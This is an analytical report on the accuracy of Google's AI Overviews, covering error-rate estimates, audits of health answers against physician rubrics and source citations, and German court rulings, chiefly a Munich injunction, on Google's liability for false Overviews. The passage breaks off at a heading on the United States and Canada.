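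News outlets assumed different shares of searches that show an Overview, usually without saying so. TechSpot reported more than 57 million errors an hour, which matches an Overview on every search and an error rate of 10 percent. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) reported up to 225 billion errors a year, which matches Overviews on half of searches. The Times wrote of "tens of millions" an hour, which requires an Overview on at least two in five searches.

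How often Overviews appear depends heavily on the searches sampled. Grossman and colleagues found them on 51.5 percent of a sample of real users' searches, 17 percent of searches for products on Amazon's site, 95 percent of explanation requests taken from Reddit, and 8 percent of searches for trending topics. Even in the Washington University sample, the rate rose to 32 percent on 2 April 2026, when Artemis II launched.

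None of the three totals estimates everyday errors, and a better trigger rate would not fix that. The 9 percent error rate applies to SimpleQA questions, while many real searches, such as a bank's name typed to reach its website, contain no question that an Overview could get wrong. The error rate and the trigger rate are also connected, because Google tries to show Overviews where it expects them to do well. When a search brought up no Overview at first, Oumi repeated it, so its sample may include answers that most people would not have seen. On the other hand, the calculation counts only errors in the main answer.

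Google handles so many searches that almost any assumption produces an alarming total number of errors. With Overviews on 13.7 percent of searches and only 1 percent of them wrong, there would still be about 780,000 errors an hour. The number of errors each reader sees is easier to interpret. Someone who reads ten Overviews a day would see about six wrong answers a week at Oumi's rate, and two at a rate of 3 percent.

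### The same search on another day

An Overview can also change from one search to the next. The Times noted that the same question, asked twice within seconds, may get one accurate answer and one false one. Xu and colleagues compared thousands of searches that trended on more than one day. An Overview appeared on both days or on neither 96 percent of the time, but when it appeared on both, the wording was identical in fewer than one case in a thousand.

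News explains some of this, since the facts about a trending topic can change overnight. Grossman and colleagues controlled for news by running 100 searches twice at the same time. They measured the overlap in sources with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. It was 0.78 for ordinary results and 0.66 for Overviews. They also made trivial edits to 200 searches, such as changing "what is" to "what's", and found that the sources of Overviews changed much more than ordinary results did. When the sources changed, the text tended to change too.

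Google might answer the same question differently a minute later, so searching again is a poor way to check an Overview, and two people can receive different answers. This also limits what a single round of testing can show, including Oumi's 91 percent average.

### Other audits in 2026

Grossman and colleagues did not measure an error rate, but they did find an error. On the day of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua in December 2025, before the match had taken place, they searched for who had won. The Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that claim. Google had announced limits on satire and user-written posts a year and a half earlier.

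They also found that a third of the Overviews on 1,000 debate questions, such as whether robots should serve in the military, began with a yes or a no. Accuracy tests cannot score these answers because there is no fact to compare them with.

Other auditors chose subjects where they expected trouble. Australian researchers reported that Overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026, *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*). Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches on children's accounts and rated Google's AI search features an "unacceptable risk" (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*). Its findings included inaccurate answers. Google disputes Common Sense Media's report. Audits like these are useful for finding dangerous answers, but they can't give a general error rate because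 the searches were picked for their risk.

The choice of questions can also make AI look accurate. In February 2026, Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI research institute, tested six chatbots on multiple-choice questions written from the same day's BBC reports. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right. Accuracy fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise, as people's questions often do.

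### Wrong compared with what?

Whether a 9 percent error rate is good or bad depends on how often people would have been wrong without AI Overviews. Oumi tested only Overviews, so its figures do not show whether ordinary search results would have done better.

SimpleQA allows a rough comparison between Overviews and people searching the web. A third trainer looked up answers to 1,000 of its questions online and got 94.4 percent right, according to OpenAI's automatic grader. Overviews got 91 percent. The trainers were paid to be careful, and OpenAI had already removed the questions on which the first two disagreed, which made the rest easier for the third. A hurried person who reads one result would probably do worse. On questions of this kind, Overviews seem to be slightly less accurate than careful research and may be about as accurate as a quick search, while taking much less effort.

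There is little direct evidence for that last comparison. Liz Reid said in 2024 that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but gave no figures, and *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared the two only for baby care and pregnancy. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compared Chinese search engines with AI overviews on yes-or-no questions. The overviews got more than 82 percent right when the correct answer was yes and less than 60 percent when it was no, and were not clearly more accurate than the search engines. Google's Overviews may not share this bias towards yes, since the companies and models are different, but if they do, people who search for confirmation of a false belief are more likely to get it.

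In Oumi's Bob Marley museum example, someone searching without an Overview might well have opened the same Wikipedia article and picked the wrong year. In the Hulk Hogan example, however, Punwasi would have learned of Hogan's death from the first headline. A list of links may include pages that contradict a wrong one, and a reader can notice the disagreement. An Overview merges the pages into one text, which can hide it.

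To measure the difference, researchers could give several thousand people the same questions, show some of them ordinary results, some a featured snippet and some an Overview, and record what each person believes afterwards. The questions should come from real searches and include some with false premises. This test would count the errors people make when using ordinary results as well as those they pick up from Google's snippets and Overviews, and it wouldn't require access to Google's systems.

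## Health answers in AI Overviews

Many people act on what they read about illness, medicines and pregnancy. In early January 2026 the Guardian, a British newspaper, reported that it had run health searches on Google and shown the AI Overviews to charities and medical experts. Several called the answers misleading or wrong. Google disputed the findings but soon stopped showing Overviews for some of the searches.

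### The Guardian's examples

Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* describes the main cases. One Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that patients who followed it might not be well enough to have treatment. Another Overview listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind said that some Overviews about psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid seeking help.

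The AI Overviews that Google removed were about liver tests. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), people who asked for the normal range got many numbers with little context and no allowance for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with liver disease whose results fell inside the range might think they were healthy and delay seeing a doctor.

Google told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". It said the Overviews it could assess linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It also said that Overviews were "on a par" with featured snippets for accuracy. Google later told Gizmodo that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances "the information was not inaccurate".

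Google's clinicians and the Guardian's experts could both be right about the liver tests, because a list of correct numbers can still mislead a reader who doesn't know whom they apply to. Google's reply is less convincing on pancreatic cancer, because the charity objected to the advice itself.

By 11 January Google had removed the Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about "liver function tests". The removals covered specific phrases, not all health searches, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Storyboard18, an Indian marketing news site, reported that reworded versions of the liver searches still brought up Overviews at first, though later checks found none. Google does not comment on individual removals, so outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the cause or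 blocked more phrases. Blocking phrases could miss some searches, because people can word a question about liver tests in dozens of ways.

The Guardian's examples can't show how often health answers fail, because measuring that takes a large set of questions and a medical standard for grading the answers.

### Marking an Overview with a physician's rubric

For *Does the Citation Matter?*, researchers at Northwestern University in Illinois took questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations. They kept the 3,611 that were in English, concerned a health problem and were specific enough for a medical professional to answer. They sent each one to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026, and 96.4 percent brought up an AI Overview.

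Every HealthBench conversation has a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for marking the answer. Each criterion has up to 10 points, positive for something a good answer should include and negative for something it should avoid. The score is the points earned minus the points lost, divided by the maximum positive points.

Suppose somebody writes, "I forgot my warfarin tablet yesterday. What should I do now?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding. The last criterion in the rubric below comes from HealthBench, and the others are invented.

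| Criterion | Points | Overview A | Overview B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to skip the missed tablet and take the next one at the usual time | +6 | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +5 | No | Yes |
| Suggests telling the clinic about the missed tablet | +5 | No | Yes |
| Suggests writing down the missed dose | +4 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a double dose after a missed one | −8 | No | Yes |
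| Total out of 20 | | 6 (30%) | 6 (30%) |

Overview A is correct but incomplete, and it gets the same score as Overview B, which is thorough but dangerous. Readers can't tell from a low total whether an answer was false or just incomplete, so the separate scores for accuracy and completeness are more useful. In this example, the first and last criteria are about accuracy and the other three are about completeness. Overview A would get full marks for accuracy and none for completeness.

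The real Overviews earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy and 21.6 percent for completeness. Across all criteria, including communication and awareness of context, they earned 38.2 percent.

### Why most lost points were omissions

The average Overview scored 54.2 percent for accuracy. The researchers attribute 89 percent of the lost points to missing content and 11 percent to stated errors, which means the average Overview lost about 41 of 100 points to omissions and about 5 to errors.

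The design of the rubrics makes this likely. About 70 percent of the criteria reward content, and an answer earns those points only if it includes the item. Penalties apply only to mistakes that a physician thought to list. The median rubric had 12 criteria, while the Overviews averaged 283 words. OpenAI developed the rubrics for chatbot answers that were slightly longer than Overviews, and longer Overviews tended to score a little higher.

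The questions were also unlike ordinary searches. Their median length was 31 words, and 1,445 of them were conversations with several messages, each of which the researchers combined into a single Google search. They acknowledge this limitation, and repeated the analysis on 1,714 single questions of no more than 44 words. The combined score for accuracy and completeness was 39.6 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for the full set, so the long questions do not explain the low scores. The number of criteria physicians set for an answer mattered more. Overviews scored 76.7 percent on questions with two or three criteria, most of which were standard points that apply to many conversations, and 35.7 percent on questions with eight or more.

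Leaving out the signs of internal bleeding could be fatal, which makes it a much more serious omission than leaving out advice to write down a missed tablet. The liver test answers were also incomplete, and the experts objected mainly to the lack of context for the numbers.

The Northwestern team did not score the ordinary search results against the same rubrics. Most web pages would probably leave out a good deal too, since they weren't written to answer one patient's question. The audit shows that Overviews fall well short of what a physician would want to tell a patient, but it doesn't show that people would have learned more from the links below.

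### Harmful advice and emergencies

For 2,065 of the Overviews, the rubric listed at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid. About 460 of these Overviews (22.2 percent) made such a claim. One recommended checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days.

This rate applies to questions where a physician foresaw a particular mistake, and mistakes are probably easy to make on those questions. If none of the other Overviews contained a harmful claim, the rate for the whole set would be about 13 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because nobody had listed errors to look for in those other Overviews. The rate also varied by type of question, at 13 percent for possible emergencies and 35 percent for questions that tested whether an answer went into enough depth.

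The Overviews looked much safer on a standard, general check for factually incorrect information. Of the 861 Overviews it applied to, 93.4 percent passed, but 28 percent of those that passed still made a specific error that a physician had listed. This is likely because markers find more mistakes when they know exactly which ones to look for than when they have only a general instruction.

The researchers used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to mark the answers because they had no clinical training and there were 41,180 criteria to check. They tested it on 3,000 answers that physicians had also graded. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.71 against the physicians, who scored 0.68 against one another. This is reassuring, but the test covered only HealthBench's standard criteria, whereas about 85 percent of the criteria in the audit were specific to one conversation,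 including the penalties behind the 22.2 percent figure. The researchers advise against reading their results as absolute measures of quality.

AI Overviews did best on emergencies. Of 413 questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9 percent got an answer that sent the person to care with suitable urgency. The other 21 did not, and any such failure could be fatal.

### Sources and missing links

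Google defends its health answers partly by pointing to their sources, so the Northwestern researchers compared the pages that Overviews cited with the first five ordinary results for the same question. Overviews cited only 44.4 percent of those top results. Their citations included a smaller share of hospitals and public health services than the top results did, and a larger share of commercial health sites. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, supplied 8.0 percent of the top results but 4.7 percent of the citations. Britain's National Health Service supplied 3.1 and 1.5 percent, and WebMD, a commercial site, supplied 1.4 and 2.0 percent.

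The difference in quality was small. The researchers scored the pages on six criteria from two established checklists for health websites, and the ordinary top results did better than the cited pages on four. The largest gap was in the share of pages from a qualified author or a recognised institution, which was 64 percent for the top results and 59 percent for the cited pages. The US National Institutes of Health was the largest single source, with about 12 percent of the pages in each group.

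About one in ten Overviews cited no sources. The share was 17.6 percent for high-risk questions and 6.4 percent for low-risk ones. Long questions account for much of that gap, because among shorter questions the shares were 7.5 and 4.3 percent.

Many factual statements had no citation, even in Overviews with sources. The researchers counted each paragraph or bullet point as one statement, for a total of 24,060. Of these, 17.8 percent were headings or conversational remarks, and 20.8 percent were factual but had no citation. About one in four factual statements therefore had no citation.

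### How 47 percent became 57

HallOumi, Oumi's checker, compared the cited statements with their sources and found support for 47.1 percent of the 12,175 it could check. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped its head, and the Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

HallOumi was too strict. When two people judged 100 statements by hand, they found that the pages supported 67, and HallOumi had recognised only 51 of those, or 76.1 percent. Of the 33 that the pages did not support, it had wrongly passed three, or 9.1 percent. These two rates allow a correction. If *s* is the true share of supported statements, the share that HallOumi passes should be

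0.761 × *s* + 0.091 × (1 − *s*).

Setting this equal to the 0.471 that it passed gives *s* = 0.567, or 56.7 percent. The correction relies on only 100 statements, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 45.3 to 68.6 percent. Even at the top of that range, almost a third of cited statements would lack support on the pages Google attached to them.

### Why supported answers were no more accurate

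The researchers found that Overviews that stuck more closely to their sources did not give better medical advice. The rank correlation between an Overview's share of supported statements and its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Overviews without citations scored 40.4 percent and those with citations scored 39.2 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

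The researchers offer three possible explanations, which could all apply at once:

- The web pages may be out of date or may differ from medical consensus, so an Overview that follows them closely can still lose points.
- Gemini may answer mainly from what it learned in training, so the pages have little influence on the content.
- The model may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards, so the links do not show where the information came from.

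Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they did not compare Gemini's answers with and without web search. The second and third explanations would be awkward for Google, which tells users that Overviews are based on web results.

Another possible reason is that most lost points were for omissions. An Overview can match its sources perfectly and still leave out half of what a physician would mention. Both automatic markers also made errors, which would make any real relationship between the two measures look weaker. The shorter questions showed a slight correlation of 0.06. The result is good evidence that links do not make a health answer complete, but weaker evidence that they have no bearing on whether its statements are true.

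Having links beside a health answer is very weak evidence that the advice is good. Following a link can still show that a claim is unsupported, and the page may contain warnings that the Overview left out.

### Two answers on the same page

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, an earlier study by researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere, compared Overviews with featured snippets, which Google told the Guardian were equally accurate. In April 2025, the researchers asked Google 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy. They took most of the questions from a public log of real Bing searches and reworded some to test the effect of phrasing. An Overview appeared for 84 percent of the questions and a snippet for about a third.

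The two appeared together for 322 questions and disagreed in 32.3 percent of them. When only the highlighted text was compared, which a hurried reader is most likely to see, the figure was 40.7 percent.

Few of the disagreements were direct contradictions. The two boxes gave opposite answers in 1.8 percent of the pairs, or about six cases. In 18.7 percent the numbers differed, as when one box gave around 6 months as the age when babies can start cereal and the other gave 7 or 8. Another 11.8 percent differed in other ways, such as how they described a risk or its conditions. On ice cream in pregnancy, for example, the Overview specified pasteurised milk and no raw eggs, while the snippet treated ice cream like any other sugary food.

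A disagreement between the Overview and the snippet is a problem for the reader, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. In one direct contradiction, the Overview called lunch meat generally safe in pregnancy but recommended heating it, while the snippet called it unsafe. In another, the Overview was more cautious, warning against feta cheese that the snippet listed as safe. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage, so a helpful answer has to mention whether the milk was pasteurised.

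These cases make Google's statement that the two features are equally accurate a weak reassurance. They don't disprove it, since two features can be right equally often and be wrong about different things. According to a 2024 survey that the researchers cite, 85 percent of pregnant women looked up pregnancy information on Google and only 42 percent checked what they found with their doctors.

Only 11 percent of Overviews and 7 percent of snippets contained advice to consult a professional. The researchers point out that no standard exists for which answers need this advice, and some questions, such as how long baby acne lasts, don't require a doctor. The rate was higher among the reworded questions, most of which asked whether something was safe, but even there most answers contained no such advice. This result is compatible with the high rate of emergency referrals in the Northwestern audit,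 because HealthBench's emergency questions describe people who need urgent help, and few searches about baby care do.

The audit also found 157 Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users, leaving them only in the code of the results pages. Of these, 16 percent had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1 percent of the visible ones. The hidden Overviews also disagreed with the snippet much more often, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google was evidently filtering out some of its worst answers at the last moment, so the visible Overviews make the model's answers look better than they are.

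Rewording a question had little effect on the tone of the answer. The researchers compared 118 questions in neutral, positive and negative versions, such as whether a food is safe or unsafe, and found no statistically significant tendency for answers to agree with the wording. This is some evidence against the bias towards "yes" that researchers found in Chinese AI overviews. However, the tendency was close to statistically significant, and the questions covered only pregnancy and baby care.

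### 95 percent or 57 percent

In Xu and colleagues' study of trending searches, the cited pages supported 94.8 percent of the claims in health Overviews, a much better result than the Northwestern team found. The Northwestern researchers refer to the Xu study's overall result and describe its searches as non-medical, so they do not discuss its health figure.

| | Baby care and pregnancy | Trending health searches | HealthBench questions |
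|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Searches | 1,508 | 278 | 3,611 |
| Searches with an Overview | 84% | 27% | 96% |
| Overviews | 1,272 | 74 | 3,481 |
| Comparison | Overview with the snippet on the same page | Each claim with all the cited pages | Each statement with the pages attached to it |
| Result | 32% of pairs disagreed | 95% of claims supported | 57% of statements supported |

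A good part of the gap between 95 and 57 percent probably comes from which pages each study checked. If an Overview cited eight pages but attached the wrong one to a correct sentence about fever, Xu and colleagues would still count the sentence as supported if another of the eight confirmed it. The Northwestern researchers would count it as unsupported, because they were checking whether the page Google linked beside a sentence supported it.

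The model that checked the trending searches was also slightly too lenient, while HallOumi was too strict. After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, the gap is still 38 percentage points.

The questions also differed. A trending health search might concern an outbreak or a celebrity's illness, and news reports would answer it directly. A HealthBench question often describes one person's symptoms, medicines and worries, and no single page deals with that combination. But within the HealthBench set, support before correction was only slightly higher for the simplest questions (52 percent) than for the most complex (46 percent). Either the difficulty of the questions explains only a small part of the gap, or even the simplest HealthBench questions are much harder to find sources for than trending searches.

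The 95 percent figure also comes from only 74 Overviews, all on subjects that were in the news during one 40-day period. It is reasonable evidence that Overviews on popular health topics mostly repeat what their sources contain, but neither it nor the 57 percent figure is an accuracy rate. The 57 percent figure is more relevant to someone who describes their own symptoms to Google, particularly if they intend to check the answer by following the link beside each statement.

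Both teams have published their data and code. Running each checker on the other team's Overviews would show how much of the gap comes from the method rather than the questions.

### Where Google could hold back

Google promised in 2024 to tighten the conditions for showing Overviews on health questions, but they still appear more often on health searches than on most others. The study of trending searches found them on 26.6 percent of health searches, about twice the overall rate. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, analyzed 146 million results pages and found Overviews on 44.1 percent of medical searches, more than double the rate across all those pages, according to Search Engine Journal.

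The Northwestern researchers want Gemini to prefer academic and government sources. They also urge Google to turn Overviews off, or have them refer people to a doctor, when a health question is too complex or risky. But in their own results, answers about possible emergencies, which they classed as high-risk, scored best of any group, and nearly all of them told people to get help. Turning those Overviews off could remove a useful warning. A more selective rule would target the kinds of question where harmful claims were most common, such as those that need a detailed answer or involve uncertain medical evidence.

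In November 2026, Liver UK (2026) announced that it had signed an open letter to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, along with Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and others. The signatories asked the government for safety standards for AI-generated health information, trusted British sources, and monitoring of the effects on patients.

Every study described here measured the answers but not what happened to the people who read them. Monitoring would fill this gap, which is the largest in the evidence. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no way to report it. If a reassuring Overview led a patient to delay a liver appointment, hospital records would show only the delay.

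## Courts on who answers for a false AI Overview

Most lawsuits over Google's AI answers concern reputations and few concern health, probably partly because a company that an Overview accuses of fraud can find the accusation by searching for its own name and take a screenshot as evidence, while patients misled by an Overview may never find out. German judges have gone furthest in holding Google responsible. In May 2026 a court in Munich decided that an Overview is Google's own statement, and that Google is responsible for it much as a newspaper is responsible for its articles.

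### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

The plaintiffs before Munich Regional Court I (2026) were a publishing house with twelve imprints, which sells through an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam") to the shop's name. On 20 January 2026, that search produced an Overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid, and frequent changes of name, followed by advice not to pay unjustified demands and to find a specialised lawyer.

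Six days later the same search produced a different text, which also began with "Yes". It added an accusation that customers were billed for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls they could not remember.

Google's software had mixed up the publishers with other businesses. The first source in both Overviews was a law firm's warning about another business, which did not mention the publishers. The association of German publishers and booksellers confirmed in an affidavit that no connection existed, and Google offered no substantial argument against this.

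The publishers' lawyer sent Google a formal demand by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, so the lawyer submitted the complaint again. On 10 February the search still brought up similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The Overview changed in the meantime, and a later version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. By then the publishers wanted a binding promise that the accusations would not return, and Google had not given one.

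### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

Under German law, anyone who makes an unlawful statement, or visibly adopts somebody else's, is directly liable for it. A search engine that merely links to the statement has much more limited liability. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that search engines need not check pages in advance and have to act only when somebody alerts them to an obvious violation. It reasoned that people could not navigate the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check would threaten the search engines' existence. Google relied on this ruling and on a 2013 ruling about autocomplete suggestions.

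The Munich judges found that neither ruling applied, first because of how the Overviews were written. The Overviews answered the question with a "Yes", sorted the accusations under headings that appeared on none of the cited pages, and finished with advice, whereas a results page shows links and short excerpts. The judges held that Google must answer for what the software produces because Google introduced it and is the only party that can influence its algorithms.

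The court gave most weight to the claims Google's software had added. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or mentioned frequent name changes. Nobody had published these accusations before the Overview, so Google could not have been passing on someone else's words.

The judges also noted that the publishers could not sue the law firm, because its article had not accused them of anything. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, as a search engine does, nobody would be liable for a false statement that takes some investigation to disprove. PPC Land counts this gap as the third ground for the ruling. It is a reason not to extend the search-engine rules to Overviews and has no bearing on who wrote the text, but it is the most practical of the court's arguments.

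Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but gave the court no evidence for this. The judges saw no need to give Overviews the protection search engines have, since links already make the internet's mass of information manageable and an Overview adds convenience.

### What Google would have to check

The 2018 ruling was also based on how hard it is for a search engine to find out whether the pages it lists are right, since it has no dealings with the people who write them. The Munich judges pointed out that Google can check an Overview without contacting anybody, by comparing it with the pages it is based on. They did not decide whether Google has to do this only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google still had not done it. But they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

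The patent and trade-mark law firm Grünecker thinks, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), that this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship. That seems right, because this part would change how Google handles every serious complaint. Checking the sources would have caught the worst error in this case within minutes, since the first cited page did not name the publishers.

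But such a check can only test whether an Overview matches its sources, and an Overview that does can still be unlawful. Google showed the court customer reviews that complained about poor service, late deliveries and unjustified reminders, and some of the accusations in the Overview may have come from these reviews. The judges prohibited those accusations too. They held that anonymous reviews prove nothing and that Google had put the complaints into its own words.

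The ruling's reach depends on which argument survives an appeal. If an Overview is Google's own statement because Google's software wrote and arranged it, the same is true of every Overview. If it is Google's statement because the software added claims, companies could sue only over the additions. Xu and colleagues found no unsupported claims in about 40% of Overviews, so the ruling would not cover a large share of them under this narrower reading. The Munich publishers would probably also lose part of their victory, because the claims about unanswered letters and locked digital content may well have come from the reviews.

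### Readers who do not open the links

Google's lawyers argued that informed users can see from the links that an Overview summarises other people's pages, and know not to trust AI blindly. They said such users could check the text and would not read it as a statement Google vouches for.

The court answered with a long-standing rule of German press law, which protects people against headlines that are false in themselves, even when the article inside the newspaper corrects the impression, because many people read only the front page. The rule also covers teasers on websites and in apps. The Munich judges held that an Overview is also complete in itself, and that the ones in this case gave no sign that they might be unreliable. Whoever makes a statement is responsible for it even if readers could disprove it by further research.

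They added that Google's arguments were hard to reconcile. The company defended Overviews as useful, but much of that usefulness would disappear if everybody knew they had to check each link before believing the answer.

This is a strong reply, and the case offers a further argument that the judges did not use. Someone who opened the first link would have found a law firm's warning about a company with another name. Having already read the Overview's claim that the publisher traded under different names to avoid identification, a careful reader could easily have taken the warning as confirmation.

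The judges relied partly on the lack of any warning in the Overview itself. Google's help page has one, but people reading an Overview do not see that page. A prominent notice in every Overview would remove that part of the court's reasoning, but it might not protect Google, since a newspaper cannot escape liability for a false headline by printing "may contain errors" beneath it.

### Why it mattered that AI search is a business

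German law treats statements of fact, which evidence can prove or disprove, differently from opinions. Nobody has a right to spread false statements of fact that damage another person's reputation. Anyone who makes a damaging factual claim has to show that it is true, which Google could not do.

Opinions have much wider protection. They may be harsh, exaggerated or badly argued, and a court can prohibit them only after weighing the speaker's freedom against the harm. The judges classed two accusations as opinions, namely that the publishers are known for dubious practices and that they lure customers into subscription traps. "Dubious" is a judgement, and the court could not separate it from the factual part of the sentence.

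Google lost on these as well, because its opinions rested on a connection with the other companies that did not exist. The judges also gave Google's freedom of opinion less weight than usual, because an algorithm had produced the text and nobody at Google held the view it expressed. They considered AI search primarily a commercial activity and at most secondarily a contribution to public debate.

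The judges accepted that Google can in principle invoke freedom of opinion, but ranked its interest below the publishers'. They stressed that the statements had a false factual basis, so Google would probably have lost even if the judges had not called its service commercial. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the court had found such statements to have no free-speech protection, which goes further than the judgment does.

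The point could decide a later case, for example if an Overview drew an unkind conclusion from true facts. A human critic would normally win that case, but Google might lose if judges see the criticism as the by-product of a service.

The court treated AI Overviews as a commercial activity because Google offers them as part of its business. It did not ask whether they make a profit, and the legal classification does not depend on anybody buying the feature or on advertisements appearing beside it.

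### What the publishers won and lost

The court prohibited Google from repeating eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or, for members of Google's management, up to six months in custody. The order also applies outside Germany, through the European Union's rules on recognising judgments. Google argued that the disputed texts had already disappeared after its system revised them. The judges replied that the same algorithms might produce them again, and that only a promise backed by a penalty would remove the risk.

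The publishers received no money because they had asked only for an order to stop. Fines for breaking such an order go to the state. To be compensated for customers who read the Overviews in January and bought their magazines elsewhere, the publishers would have to sue separately for damages and show who those customers were.

Two of the publishers' requests failed. The first concerned the Overview's claim linking them with a debt collection agency. The judges did not consider this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, so the publishers had to disprove it, and their trade association's affidavit did not address it. The second request was to prohibit the claim that the publishers sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way. The judges found this claim in neither Overview and held that readers might at most infer it.

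That finding is puzzling. The official text published by Munich Regional Court I reproduces both Overviews, and the first ends with a warning to be extremely careful when dealing with Verlagshaus24, because it is a known scheme that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts. The judges may have taken this as a description of the scheme and not of the publisher, but few readers would make that distinction. Because of the two failures, each publisher has to pay 10 percent of the court's costs, and Google pays 80 percent.

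The ruling is preliminary. In such proceedings the parties only have to show that their factual claims are credible, often with sworn statements, and a full trial could reach a different result. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google said in June it would appeal. A company spokesperson told him that Google invests heavily in quality and that the vast majority of Overviews are accurate. This may be true, but it does not answer the publishers' complaint, because a high average does not help a company that a wrong answer describes. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists the injunction as in force. There seems to have been no decision on an appeal by early December 2026.

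An appeal can go no further than the higher regional court in Munich, because German law does not allow preliminary injunction cases to reach the Federal Court of Justice. That court, which set the 2018 rule for search engines, could therefore rule on the publishers' complaint only after a full lawsuit.

### Other German courts

Forrester wrote in October 2026 that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. One is in Munich. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, mentions two rulings that could be from the other. The Hamburg ruling is the more likely match because it also rests on personality rights, the body of German law that protects reputations.

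| Court | Date | Area of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt Regional Court | 10 September 2025 | Competition | Google won, but could be liable for a false Overview |
| Hamburg Regional Court | 23 September 2025 | Personality rights | Ruling against a chatbot's invented claim |
| Hamm Higher Regional Court | 12 May 2026 | Unfair competition | Company responsible for AI output; appeal allowed |
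| Munich Regional Court I | 28 May 2026 | Personality rights | Injunction against Google |
| Berlin Regional Court II | 1 June 2026 | Trade marks, unfair competition | Google won |

In the Frankfurt case, plastic surgeons complained about an Overview on a medical procedure. According to PPC Land, the judges accepted that an objectively wrong Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. They dismissed the case because the text, read as a whole, was not false, whereas the Munich publishers' case involved a clear falsehood.

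Vetrugno sees the rulings as converging, with different courts reaching the same conclusion under different statutes. The agreement is real but weaker than it appears, because one of the decisions concerned a chatbot, one found no false statement, and the Berlin court, which he does not mention, reached the opposite conclusion.

In the Berlin case, a company accused Google of using its trade marks after AI Overviews named cheap imitations of its branded perfumes and linked to the shops that sold them. The judges decided that a reasonably attentive user would see the text as a search format based on other people's websites and know that Google does not sell perfume. Each statement linked to a matching search result, and nothing suggested that Google had steered users towards particular shops.

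Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. The firm argues that search engines have always used automated processes to rank and organise information, so it is not obvious that writing the result in sentences makes it the company's own statement. It also expects broad liability to encourage Google to suppress too much. That is a real danger for health and consumer questions, where a company that fears lawsuits might hide a well-founded warning about a product. But suppression is the right outcome for a text that accuses a named business of fraud without any source.

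The law firm SKW Schwarz concludes in *KI Flash* (2026) that the two courts do not necessarily disagree. It says both asked whether the text looked like a search result or like a statement by the provider, and that the answer depends on how far the text departs from its sources. This explains the results well, because the perfume Overviews largely repeated the search results, while the scam Overviews invented a connection and gave advice. The legal questions also differed, because a company can be the author of a text without using the trade marks in it to sell its own goods.

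The Federal Court of Justice may settle some of this, since the court in Hamm allowed an appeal to it. The Hamm case is about unfair competition, so even after a clear decision, parties would still have to argue questions about reputation by analogy.

No court seems to have ruled on a false notification summary from Apple, but the Munich reasoning would fit such a case well. Apple's software wrote "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", which the BBC never published, so Mangione could not have sued the BBC over it. Apple could argue that a summary appears on one person's phone and that the original is a tap away. The press-law rule about front pages would probably defeat the second argument. The first is harder to answer, because a victim would first have to learn that the summary existed.

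### The United States and Canada

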